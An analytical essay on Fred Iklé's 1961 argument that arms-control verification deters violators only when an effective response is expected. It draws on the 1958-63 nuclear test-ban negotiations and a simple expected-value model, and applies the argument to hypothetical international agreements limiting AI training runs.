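# "After Detection, What?": Why Verification Deters Only Through Response

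## Verification and the nuclear test-ban debate before 1961

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, and verification means judging whether each party is complying. Suppose that, under a treaty banning nuclear tests, seismographs register a tremor in a remote part of one country. Inspectors find a recently used mine shaft, drill hundreds of feet into the rock and bring up radioactive debris, which proves that somebody exploded a bomb there. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, CIA official Herbert Scoville's account of the first East-West talks on the subject, describes a search of this kind. Once the inspectors report their findings, governments that have kept the treaty must decide whether to protest, impose sanctions, resume testing themselves, or let the matter pass.

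A state planning a secret underground test would try to guess how other states would respond before it dug the shaft. In 1960 and 1961 the sociologist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery will not stop a state that expects to gain even after other states respond.

Enforcing an arms treaty such as a test ban involves four separate jobs. The first is monitoring, or collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. Technicians at listening posts, inspectors on the ground and the intelligence services that run each state's own satellites and seismographs do this work. The second is verification, in which scientists and analysts judge from that information whether the party is complying. Third, a national government, an international commission or a court, depending on the treaty, has to declare a violation. The declaration is a political or legal act even when the science is clear,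 because the accused state can dispute the facts or say that the treaty does not cover them. The fourth job, responding, belongs to governments, above all to that of the injured party, the state whose security the breach harms, and a seismologist who does the first two jobs perfectly may have no influence over it.

### Why underground tests looked like earthquakes

Iklé wrote while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were trying to negotiate a test ban. Fallout had made testing a public issue, especially after 1954, when debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. President Eisenhower replied by proposing that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists met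 in Geneva in July and August 1958 as the Conference of Experts. The three powers opened political negotiations there on 31 October and, after one more round of tests, stopped testing.

The experts found most kinds of test easy to detect. An explosion in the air gives off sound waves, a radio pulse and radioactive dust, and the oceans carry the sound of even a small blast for thousands of kilometres. But a bomb buried deep enough keeps its debris underground, and only seismic waves reach the outside. The experts had data from only one such explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of comparable size, so a station could pick up a signal without anyone knowing what had caused it.

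The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The method needed clear readings from about five stations, but background noise tended to hide the first movement from a small event. Readings could also be faked easily by switching a few wires in a seismograph, which made an upward movement look like a downward one. For this reason, the Western scientists refused to rely on stations staffed by the suspected country.

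The number of monitoring stations needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, and the conference adopted it. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining unexplained tremors, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

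In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new underground tests in Nevada had shown the Penney network to be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb inside a large enough cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the idea in Geneva, remembered that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole." They asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to evade it.

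According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number of such earthquakes was roughly zero, but the negotiators of 1959 had only Romney's alarming estimate.

### Three inspections or seven

Because instruments could not always tell whether a seismic event was a nuclear test, on-site inspections became the main issue in the talks. The West at first wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. In February 1960 the United States proposed a quota instead. The treaty would ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, and inspectors would visit about 30 percent of the unidentified events, an average of about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. (Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, put the sample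 at 20 percent.) The drafters thought this would be enough to deter cheating. If inspectors chose sites at random, a state that hid one test among earthquakes would have faced about a 30 percent chance of an inspection, and the inspectors might still have found nothing.

To the Soviet leaders every visit was an opening for spies. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His negotiators held that the number of visits was a political matter, while the West wanted technical criteria to set it. The chapter on the talks in the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* and the history by Richards and Zavales together give this sequence of positions:

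| Date | Annual inspections in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20, no exact figure | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Ban without underground tests | Offer withdrawn |

Part of the remaining gap over the number of inspections came from a misunderstanding. Late in 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its arms control records, the Soviets apparently came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that eight to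 ten was already a substantial cut and that he had hoped for a matching Soviet move. Kennedy later lowered the number to seven. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically safe enough to propose it.

Seismology could not determine whether three inspections were too few or seven were enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The gap between the numbers has come to symbolize the failure to agree on a complete ban, perhaps too neatly, since the two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations and what inspectors could do once they arrived. According to the National Academies chapter, probably no one can say whether agreeing on a number would have settled the other disputes. Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three on 2 July 1963, and later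 that month the negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

### Why the experts stopped at detection

Five years of argument produced detailed plans for finding a hidden test and very little about how to respond to one. This was partly because Eisenhower had put the question to scientists, and the physicists and seismologists addressed detection, which they had the instruments to study. The full title of their conference described it as a study of "the Possibility of Detecting Violations," and Western delegates worked hard to keep politics off its agenda. The American panel that did the preparatory work, led by Bethe, included no diplomat or political scientist.

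Supporters and opponents of a test ban both assumed that a state that fears exposure will not cheat. Scoville reasoned that if inspectors visited the unexplained larger events and a random sample of smaller ones, a violator "could not feel secure against exposure," and he concluded that such a system would deter secret tests above one kiloton. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy's officials considered eight to ten inspections a year sufficient to deter cheating. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest against a ban, compared the contest to one between police and bootleggers, in which the bootlegger has the advantage. Teller and Scoville disagreed about whether the chance of getting caught was high enough to deter cheating, but neither argument depended on what would happen to a violator after detection.

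When the Soviet Union presented a five-article draft treaty late in 1958, the Western delegates objected that it contained no sanctions against violators, no control organisation and no link to wider disarmament. After some weeks the Soviet side agreed to add a control commission, and the two sides began arguing about who would sit on it.

In 1961 the United States had to respond to Soviet tests that it had not needed to detect. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began the next day. No formal moratorium bound either side by then, so this was hardly a treaty violation, but it came as a complete surprise, and the United States was not ready to respond. Its weapons laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable, for fear that the purchase would look like preparation to test. The first American explosion, two weeks later, was small and underground, and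 the National Academies chapter calls those early tests essentially a political reaction. Full atmospheric testing had to wait until the following spring. In his account of the 1958 conference, Scoville had predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked getting caught in a violation, and he seems to have been right. When the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty, one of their conditions was that the country stay able to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke it. The treaty itself contained no such plan for a response.

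### Iklé and others who wrote about enforcement

Fred Charles Iklé (1924–2011) was born in Switzerland, took a doctorate in sociology at the University of Chicago and wrote his first book about the effects of bombing on cities. While at RAND, he set out his argument in a 1960 memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection*. The better-known version, "After Detection – What?", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. He later faced the problem in office as director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from July 1973 to January 1977, and then served as under secretary of defense for policy under President Reagan.

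Others were also considering what should follow detection. In May 1960 he and Scoville attended a closed conference at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where participants discussed drafts for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*. In one of its essays, the Harvard international lawyer Louis Sohn wrote about adjudication and enforcement. He expected violators to contest the charges. A state might claim, for example, that its paramilitary unit was a training camp for athletes. Sohn wanted an international tribunal to settle such disputes. He thought sanctions should match the offence and increase gradually. For a serious breach by a state, he proposed economic measures first and then cancelling the treaty, after which the other parties could rearm enough to restore the balance.

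Sohn conceded that the Cold War had shown how little economic sanctions could do against a superpower. That left cancelling the treaty, or threatening to, as the remedy against the two states that mattered most in a test ban. He thought the prospect of a new arms race, and of being blamed for it, would make most violators comply again. He wanted injured states to prove their case to the tribunal before withdrawing, but would have let them take preliminary steps in an emergency. He gave more attention to who would authorize withdrawal than to whether a government would then want to pay for an arms race.

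By November 1962 the connection appeared in general surveys of the subject. In *Arms inspection*, Lawrence Finkelstein (1962) described the tasks of inspection as detecting violations, deterring them and reassuring the parties. He attributed deterrence to the threat of detection together with the reprisals that would follow.

### The terms of an AI agreement

People who design agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same questions, and Daley recommends the 1963 episode to them as required study. A developer creates an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. Large runs use thousands of AI chips, processors built for fast arithmetic of this kind, in data centres that are fairly easy to see because they draw a great deal of power. Proposals therefore often centre on a compute threshold,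 a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The numbers a run produces, called model weights, make up the trained model, and anyone who has the file that contains them can copy it. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training. Daley examines a hypothetical US-Chinese arrangement in which each side would declare its largest runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

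## Iklé's argument, premise by premise

Iklé developed his argument around one treaty, the nuclear test ban that the three powers were still negotiating in Geneva. He mentioned the Antarctic Treaty, the Korean armistice and the disarmament conference of the 1930s only in passing. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the main passages of the *Foreign Affairs* article and summarises the rest. The argument in the quoted passages has four steps, and a critic can object to each.

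1. A state that considers cheating compares what it would gain with what it expects to suffer. Iklé treated each government as a single actor that makes this comparison for the whole country, and governments often don't work like that. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, describe how the German army of the 1920s set out to evade the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles while civilian leaders either sympathised or were too weak to resist. The officers who chose to cheat were not the people who would have to answer for it abroad.

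2. Discovery is not itself a penalty. A seismograph reading costs the violator nothing until somebody acts on it, and so Iklé wrote that "what counts are the political and military consequences". A critic can reply that exposure hurts even if nobody retaliates, because a state caught lying about one treaty will find it harder to negotiate the next. Iklé could count that lost trust among the consequences, but then the premise is true partly by definition.

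3. A state that expects discovery can plan to escape the penalty. Even if inspectors are very likely to find a violation, a government may go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". But it cannot know beforehand that its plan will work. Soviet leaders built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, because they assumed that they could live with the American response. According to Koch and colleagues, Washington demanded for more than six years that they dismantle it, and eventually prevailed. A more cautious government might hold back simply because it can't predict the reaction.

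4. Detection therefore deters only as far as the violator expects an effective reaction. This follows for a state that wants to cheat, but it may explain little about the others. Roberts counts more than thirty arms control measures that the United States had joined by 2001, and he finds that many states complied with a good deal of what they had promised. Some of them presumably kept their treaties because they wanted them, without ever estimating what a breach would cost.

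### Discourage, circumvent or absorb

Iklé wanted governments to study what an opponent might do "to escape the penalty of being detected" as well as what he might do to hide. The experts in Geneva had studied hiding in detail, but nobody had studied as closely how a government might get away with a test that everyone knew about.

A violator can discourage a reaction by making it look dangerous. Iklé expected the people in the injured country who most feared nuclear war to oppose any military response as a step towards one, which would help the violator. If the violator's threats frightened enough voters or legislators, the injured government might decide that a strong response was not worth the trouble.

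Circumventing a reaction means letting it start and then diverting it into something harmless. Iklé thought that international organisations could help governments keep up the pressure on a violator, but also that a violator could exploit their weaknesses. The veto that Soviet negotiators wanted in the test-ban control commission would have been one such weakness. Germany tried to appease the victors of the First World War by complying in part when they caught it evading its disarmament terms, and Iraq did the same when United Nations inspectors caught it after the Gulf War of 1991. By early 1998, Roberts reports, Iraq had also divided the Security Council enough to prevent military action, though it lost its remaining supporters there later that year.

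A state absorbs a penalty by accepting it and keeping the gain. Whether it will do this depends on how badly it wants the forbidden weapon, and Koch and colleagues suggest that the difference in stakes and resolve between the two sides may be the most important factor in such disputes. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the agreement than the other side cared about enforcing it. A penalty can even benefit the violator. Roberts observes that Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Kim Jong Il of North Korea gained legitimacy at home by confronting Washington. An analyst who measured only the economic damage from sanctions would have overestimated how much those two leaders minded them.

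### World opinion

Iklé first considered the disapproval of the rest of the world, the possible consequence that requires the least from the injured party. He thought it was a weak penalty. "One reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short," he wrote. A state that tests a bomb in secret keeps what it has learned for as long as it keeps the weapon, while the public's anger may last a few months. He also doubted that anyone could quickly turn that anger into political or military changes that would hurt the violator.

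He still thought public opinion mattered, because elected governments need public support for any response stronger than a protest. He therefore required evidence of a violation that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". The seismologists were trying to meet a different standard. A seismologist might be sure that a tremor was an explosion, but a newspaper reader in Italy or India could not check the readings and would know only that the American and Soviet governments disagreed. If the proof came from a spy, Washington might not be able to make it public.

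Radioactive debris that an international team drilled out of the rock would come much closer to what Iklé wanted. But the features that make an international finding look impartial also slow it down. A commission with members from both blocs has to agree to send inspectors and then agree on what they found. Louis Sohn's proposed tribunal would have had a similar problem. Iklé's requirement therefore conflicts with the speed he also needed, since the public is most willing to support a response soon after the news breaks.

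The Reagan administration later failed Iklé's test. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but could not persuade other governments. Roberts writes that the affair left many American allies believing that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. He also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it. Better evidence would remove that excuse, but a government unwilling to help punish a violator could look for another.

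### The injured country's political reaction

The country harmed by the violation could also react politically, for example by breaking off other negotiations or restricting trade. Iklé saw a use for political and economic sanctions, but he expected them to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. That limits their value a good deal, because cautious governments are less likely to cheat in the first place, and a treaty's enforcers most need to deter the adventurous ones.

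He also predicted that the injured party would struggle to keep sanctions going, because other policies would seem "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". By the time anyone discovers a secret test, the violator's scientists already have their measurements, and no embargo can take those away. The injured government can still hope to gain from a trade deal or the next round of talks, which sanctions would put at risk. So a government may sincerely threaten sanctions before a violation and then have good reasons to drop them afterwards, and a violator who understands this will discount the threat from the start.

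Other governments have behaved much as Iklé predicted. By 1927, according to Koch and colleagues, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the disarmament clauses of Versailles. After a few years of sanctions on Iraq, several members of the Security Council wanted to resume normal and profitable relations with it. The political reaction is also weaker when the danger is far away. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

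Iklé concluded that political and economic sanctions would probably fail unless backed by military measures. The later record is mixed. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in moving its leaders towards the decisions Washington wanted. But Koch and colleagues thought, based on three of the four histories they studied, that a threat of occupation or attack may be the most effective way to make a reluctant state comply. That supports Iklé's view, although he had different military measures in mind.

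### Restoring the balance

Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured party to the position it would have held without the agreement. Under a test ban, the obvious restorative measure is to resume testing.

Catching up may take more than resuming the banned activity. Roberts describes restoration slightly differently, as a return to the military situation before the agreement, while Iklé's memorandum compares the injured party's position with the one it would have reached without any agreement. Suppose a test ban has been in force for three years and one side has tested secretly for the last two. If the other side resumes testing, it regains its old freedom immediately but is still behind by all the tests it would have carried out without the ban. To meet the memorandum's standard, it would also have to make up those tests, which would take longer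 and cost more.

Iklé thought that even fully restoring the balance was a weak deterrent. He described the cheater's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If nobody discovers the secret tests, or the injured party cannot respond, the violator gets ahead. If the injured party discovers the tests and restores the balance, the two sides are where they would have been without a treaty. A state that signed only because it hoped to cheat therefore has nothing to lose by cheating, even if detection becomes more likely.

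The bet is less attractive to a state that values the treaty. Such a state might have signed to save money, reduce fallout or slow its rival's weapons programme, and it would lose those benefits if the treaty collapsed, so it would not come out even. Sohn relied on this when he argued that the prospect of a new arms race would bring most violators back into compliance. He and Iklé could both be right about different governments. They disagree about how much a particular violator would miss the treaty. A simple calculation can show how the answer affects the amount of additional punishment needed.

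Restoration also takes time, as the slow American return to atmospheric testing after August 1961 showed. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for the country to stay ready to resume such tests, which in Iklé's terms was a restorative measure. It would have shortened a violator's lead but left the violator no worse off than if there had been no treaty.

Sometimes the injured party does not want the forbidden weapon back. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before it joined the treaty banning them, and Roberts points out that Russia's failure to comply was not going to make it rebuild them. The United States could improve its defences against such weapons or threaten another kind of response, but it could not sensibly restore the old balance by copying the violation.

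### Punishment and the double sacrifice

Iklé put more trust in military and political measures that go beyond restoration and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Roberts calls these measures punitive, and the punishment Iklé had in mind was an arms build-up. Roberts thinks military strikes were ruled out as a punishment because each superpower would soon be able to destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

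Iklé thought that a violation could itself motivate the injured country to spend more on its armed forces. While a treaty seems to be working, people in each country can disagree about whether the other side has peaceful intentions. Proof of cheating would remove much of that doubt. The injured country would then stop relying on negotiated limits and arm to deter the attack it now had reason to fear. A government considering a few secret tests would have to weigh their value against the possibility that its rival would be much stronger ten or twenty years later than it would otherwise have been.

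This threat is more credible than a threat of sanctions. An embargo hurts the country that imposes it and cannot undo tests that have already happened. A country that has just learned that its rival is hostile, however, may want stronger forces even if it doesn't care about punishing anyone, so it has a reason to carry out the threat. The threat does assume that the injured country would do better than the violator in an arms race. That was plausible for the United States in 1961, which had the larger economy. But a small country could double its military budget without greatly worrying a powerful neighbour that had broken a treaty.

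Punishing a violation would also hurt the injured party. Iklé wrote that those who want to prevent violations must show "their evident determination to make a double sacrifice". They would have to accept "a greater economic burden for defense" and "risk a step-up in military competition", which are two of the main things a government hopes to avoid when it signs an arms control agreement.

Their determination also has to be "evident", because a violator cannot fear resolve it does not know about. In 2018, Koch and colleagues similarly advised the American government to work out in advance which violations were likely and how it would respond. They admitted that a government might want to keep secret that it was preparing for its treaty partner to cheat, but they thought that disclosing this would send an essential message to a potential violator. The American government had done almost the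 opposite during the test moratorium, when it kept its weapons laboratories from buying cable.

Iklé called his whole set of political, economic and military measures "a program to deter evasion". Roberts judges that he was clearly pessimistic about its chances in the Cold War. That pessimism is understandable, because the response most likely to deter a violator, a military build-up, was also the hardest for an elected government to promise convincingly. A build-up costs far more than a trade embargo, and the people who feared nuclear war would resist it more strongly.

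Others hoped to design agreements that would depend less on such promises. Richard Schuster, who belonged to an arms control study group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1960s, thought arms control should aim for a stable balance of forces. A violation would then start "at worst, an arms race, not a war". If the balance were that stable, a few secret tests would gain the violator little, and a modest response might be enough to deter them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, later rejected any standard of verification that treats all violations as equally important. Iklé's double sacrifice matters most where cheating could bring a large military advantage. Threatening a full arms race over a minor breach would be disproportionate, and the violator would probably not believe the threat.

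### "Not enough" or worthless?

People now attribute a stronger claim to Iklé, that detection is worthless without political will. Roberts found that people who remembered the question "After detection—what?" usually took it as rhetorical, with "nothing" as the only possible answer. Some opponents of arms control cite it to argue that agreements are possible only between states that don't need them.

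Iklé wrote that "detecting violations is not enough". He said that a country entering an agreement must know both that it can detect a violation and that it, or the rest of the world, can react effectively. He also demanded authoritative and impartial evidence, which required more of inspectors than the scientists had asked, and this suggests that he valued detection. He answered his question, "After detection, what?", with a list of measures that governments could take.

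Iklé came closer to the popular version when he wrote that the consequences of a detected violation "alone will determine whether or not the violator stands to gain". Inspection still matters on this view, because governments cannot respond to a secret test that they know nothing about. The line does support the narrower claim that even a perfect inspection system will not deter a violator who is certain that nobody will react. That claim is only about deterrence, and it is consistent with Finkelstein's point in 1962 that detection also gives the victim of a violation an opportunity to seek redress.

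Iklé also thought a response required more than political will, which the popular version emphasizes. Political will is a government's readiness to accept the burdens and risks of responding. Iklé cared about it, but he asked more broadly whether a country would be "politically, legally and militarily in a position to react effectively". A determined government might find that the treaty gave it no right to withdraw, or that it had no test site ready. In the autumn of 1961, for example, more resolve in Washington would not have produced the missing cable any sooner.

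The opponents' argument resembles what the strategist Colin Gray called the "arms control paradox" in 1992. In a passage that Koch and colleagues quote, Gray held that worthwhile arms control regimes are "achievable only between states who do not need them", because rivals want to compete more than they want to cooperate. Iklé was asking how to enforce an agreement once rivals had one, and a reader can accept his answer without accepting Gray's explanation of why they cannot reach a useful one.

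Iklé had doubts about arms control, and Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) describes him fairly enough as a "thoughtful skeptic". But Roberts sees some irony in opponents of arms control using the name of a man who went on to run the American arms control agency. Supporters of arms control have also cited his question to argue that governments should give as much attention to looking after treaties as they gave to negotiating them.

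The Krasnoyarsk radar is good evidence for Iklé's argument. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile defence treaty, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly detect it, but the Soviet Union built one anyway. In the German and Iraqi cases, Koch and colleagues found that fear of detection and response had some deterrent effect, though far from a complete one. All four of their cases involve broken agreements, and they acknowledge that critics may call the sample skewed. We cannot tell from these cases how many governments considered cheating, expected to be caught and punished, and decided against it.

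## How detection, response and penalty combine to deter

Iklé described a cheater's prospects in words, but a formula can show how large a penalty a treaty needs and when better seismographs would help. The model below is an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for a real treaty and some of them are only a violator's guesses about other governments.

### The violator's calculation

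Suppose a state is deciding whether to break an agreement. If it cheats and nobody responds, it gains G compared with complying. G might be the military value of a few secret bomb tests. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that others discover the violation, and r the response probability, the chance that they respond effectively once they have discovered it. An effective response wipes out the gain and imposes a penalty, L, which is how much worse off the state ends up than if it had complied.

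The violator pays the penalty only if others both discover the violation and respond to it, and the chance of that is p times r. Otherwise it keeps its gain. On average, then, cheating is worth

(1 − pr)G − prL.

Complying is worth zero on this scale, so cheating stops paying once the expression falls below zero. That happens when

L/G > (1 − pr)/(pr).

Mathematicians who study inspections define deterrence in much the same way. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a state if it expects to gain less from a violation than from behaving legally. Iklé's three ways of escaping a penalty also fit the formula. A violator that can discourage or circumvent a response lowers r, and one that can absorb it has a small L.

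If r is zero, cheating is worth G whatever the value of p, so a perfect inspection system deters no better than no inspection at all. Each percentage point added to p reduces the value of cheating by r(G + L)/100. For a given gain and penalty, the same improvement in detection therefore reduces that value ten times as much when a response is certain as when its chance is one in ten.

| Detection probability (p) | Response probability (r) | Penalty must exceed the gain by a factor of |
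|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.1 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.1 |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the violator's chance of escaping detection by nine-tenths. That would probably take a lot of new equipment and many more inspections, but the penalty would still have to be about nine times the gain. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the necessary penalty to 1.2 times the gain without any new equipment.

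The last two rows swap the values of p and r and give the same answers, because the formula contains only their product. A government that is determined to respond but cannot discover violations deters nobody either. Under this model, it is therefore better to improve whichever of the two is lower, which may well be detection, than to favour response in every case. The American inspection quota of 1960 would have given a hidden test about a 30 percent chance of a visit. Even if every visit had produced proof, deterrence with an even chance of a response would have required a penalty 5.7 times the gain. Doubling the number of visits would have cut that to 2.3 times, and so would making the response certain.

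A single value of p can also hide a weak spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator needs to get past only one part of a verification system and will choose the part least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors would find an undeclared data centre 90 percent of the time but a forbidden training run inside a declared one only 40 percent of the time. The relevant p is then about 0.4, unless the second route is much more expensive for the violator.

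A state may refuse an agreement altogether rather than accept the inspections that would make p high. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to assure others of a state's compliance may also reveal enough to threaten its security. Khrushchev had this kind of worry about inspectors.

### When the only penalty is losing the treaty

If the response is purely restorative, L is zero for a violator that places no value on the treaty. Cheating is then worth (1 − pr)G, which is never negative, however high p is, and is zero only if discovery and response are both certain. This is the cheater's bet that Iklé described.

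A state that values the treaty loses something if it collapses. If V is the treaty's value to the violator and X is any punishment beyond the collapse, the total penalty is L = V + X. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.5, L has to exceed 1.2 times the gain from cheating to deter a violation. For a state that does not care about the treaty, all of that has to come from punishment. A state that values the treaty as much as the gain would need to face punishment of only about 0.2 times the gain, and one that values the treaty somewhat more would need to face none. Iklé and Sohn in effect disagreed about how much a violator would value the treaty.

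An agreement on AI could work in the same way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause work on more capable AI systems. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if its cheating leads to a race, even with no punishment beyond the end of cooperation. A detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

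That low figure assumes that a response is certain. If the two countries expected only a 50 percent chance of a response, the chance of detection would have to reach 64 percent. If they put the chance of a response below about 32 percent, no monitoring system could make compliance the better choice. Gan invented the payoffs, and he says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. His example therefore shows that a modest chance of detection can be enough to deter violations, but not that it would be enough in a real agreement between the United States and China.

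### Would the injured party respond?

So far r has been a fixed number, but in practice a government decides whether to respond after the violation, when the threat has already failed. It will respond only if it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits might include stopping further violations, recovering lost ground and discouraging the next cheater. The drawbacks might include expense, lost trade and a risk of war. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) studies agreements without third-party enforcers, which include nearly all arms control between great powers. If the injured party decides that the drawbacks of responding are too great, nobody else will respond for it.

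A violator that knew the exact benefit and cost of a response to the injured government would know whether to expect one, and r would be zero or one. Values in between express the violator's uncertainty about that government's calculation. Suppose a response would be worth 10 units to the injured government, and the violator thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from 8 to 28 units. The cost is below 10 in a tenth of that range, so r is 0.1. Now suppose the injured government spends 8 units before any violation on keeping a test site ready and buying the cable. The remaining cost is then between 0 and 20, and r rises to 0.5. If p is 0.9 and the violator knows about this preparation, the necessary penalty falls from 10.1 times the gain to 1.2 times.

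Threatening a much larger penalty is a less reliable solution, because large penalties usually hurt the country that imposes them. If p is again 0.9 and the violator thinks a penalty of twice its gain has a 40 percent chance of following discovery, cheating has an expected value of about −0.08G. If the government threatens a penalty five times as large but the violator thinks it is one-fifth as likely to act, the expected value rises to about +0.21G. The expected penalty is the same in both cases, but the violator is more likely to keep its gain in the second.

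The most credible responses are the ones the injured party would choose in its own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that verification differs from commitment because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Each state would still break the agreement if it learned that the other had done so, which makes the threat to abandon a treaty fairly credible. But abandoning the treaty is also the response with no punishment beyond V, so it may not deter a state that signed in bad faith. Iklé's military build-up could be both credible and punishing.

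Even a threat to abandon the treaty can fail to deter, because carrying it out may be too dangerous. In Gan's main example, a country that catches its rival restarts its own programme because that gives it a payoff of 1.0, against 0.6 for waiting. These payoffs assume that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. In the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of his model, the risk is 80 percent if the race begins at the start of the pause. The leading country would then rather let its rival get ahead than join a race that would probably destroy them both. Its rival can work this out, so Gan concludes that in this case "no monitoring can deter". The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable.

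The more dangerous a race would be, the more both countries gain from the pause, and the less believable it is that either would answer a violation by racing. The danger that leads people to want an agreement therefore also weakens the threat meant to enforce it. The countries would need a response that hurts the violator without restarting the race.

### False alarms

A government also hesitates when it isn't sure that a violation took place. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of violating a treaty in any given year, and monitoring raises an alarm in 90 percent of the years with a violation and 10 percent of the years without one. On average, a thousand such years would include 50 with a violation, 45 of which raise an alarm, and 950 without one, 95 of which raise a false alarm. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so a government that receives one should put the chance of a violation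 at about 32 percent.

If the false alarm rate is 1 percent, the years of compliance produce only about ten alarms and the chance rises to 83 percent. The detection probability is 90 percent in both cases.

Under the rule O'Neill (1991) gives in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a government deciding whether to accuse should compare the expected value of accusing with that of staying silent, given how likely the other side is to be guilty. If a wrongful accusation would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, the government should accuse when it thinks guilt is more likely than innocence. If it applied the same rule to its response, it would ignore the alarm that is right 32 percent of the time and act on the one that is right 83 percent of the time, so fewer false alarms would raise r from zero to one. If a wrongful response would do four times as much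 harm as a justified one would do good, the threshold rises to 80 percent, which the better alarm only just exceeds. Responses such as military action could easily require still more certainty.

False alarms also weaken deterrence by reducing the reward for complying. If governments respond to false alarms as readily as to real ones, an innocent state risks the penalty too. With p at 0.9, r at 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the penalty has to be about 1.4 times the gain instead of 1.2. This increase is small, and the damage to the injured party's confidence seems much more important.

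O'Neill objects to describing a verification system by its detection probability alone. In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, described the intelligence agencies' scale, on which a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence" and a 10 to 50 percent chance as "low". An agency could reach 100 percent by treating every scrap of evidence as a detection, but the treaty would collapse because of the false accusations.

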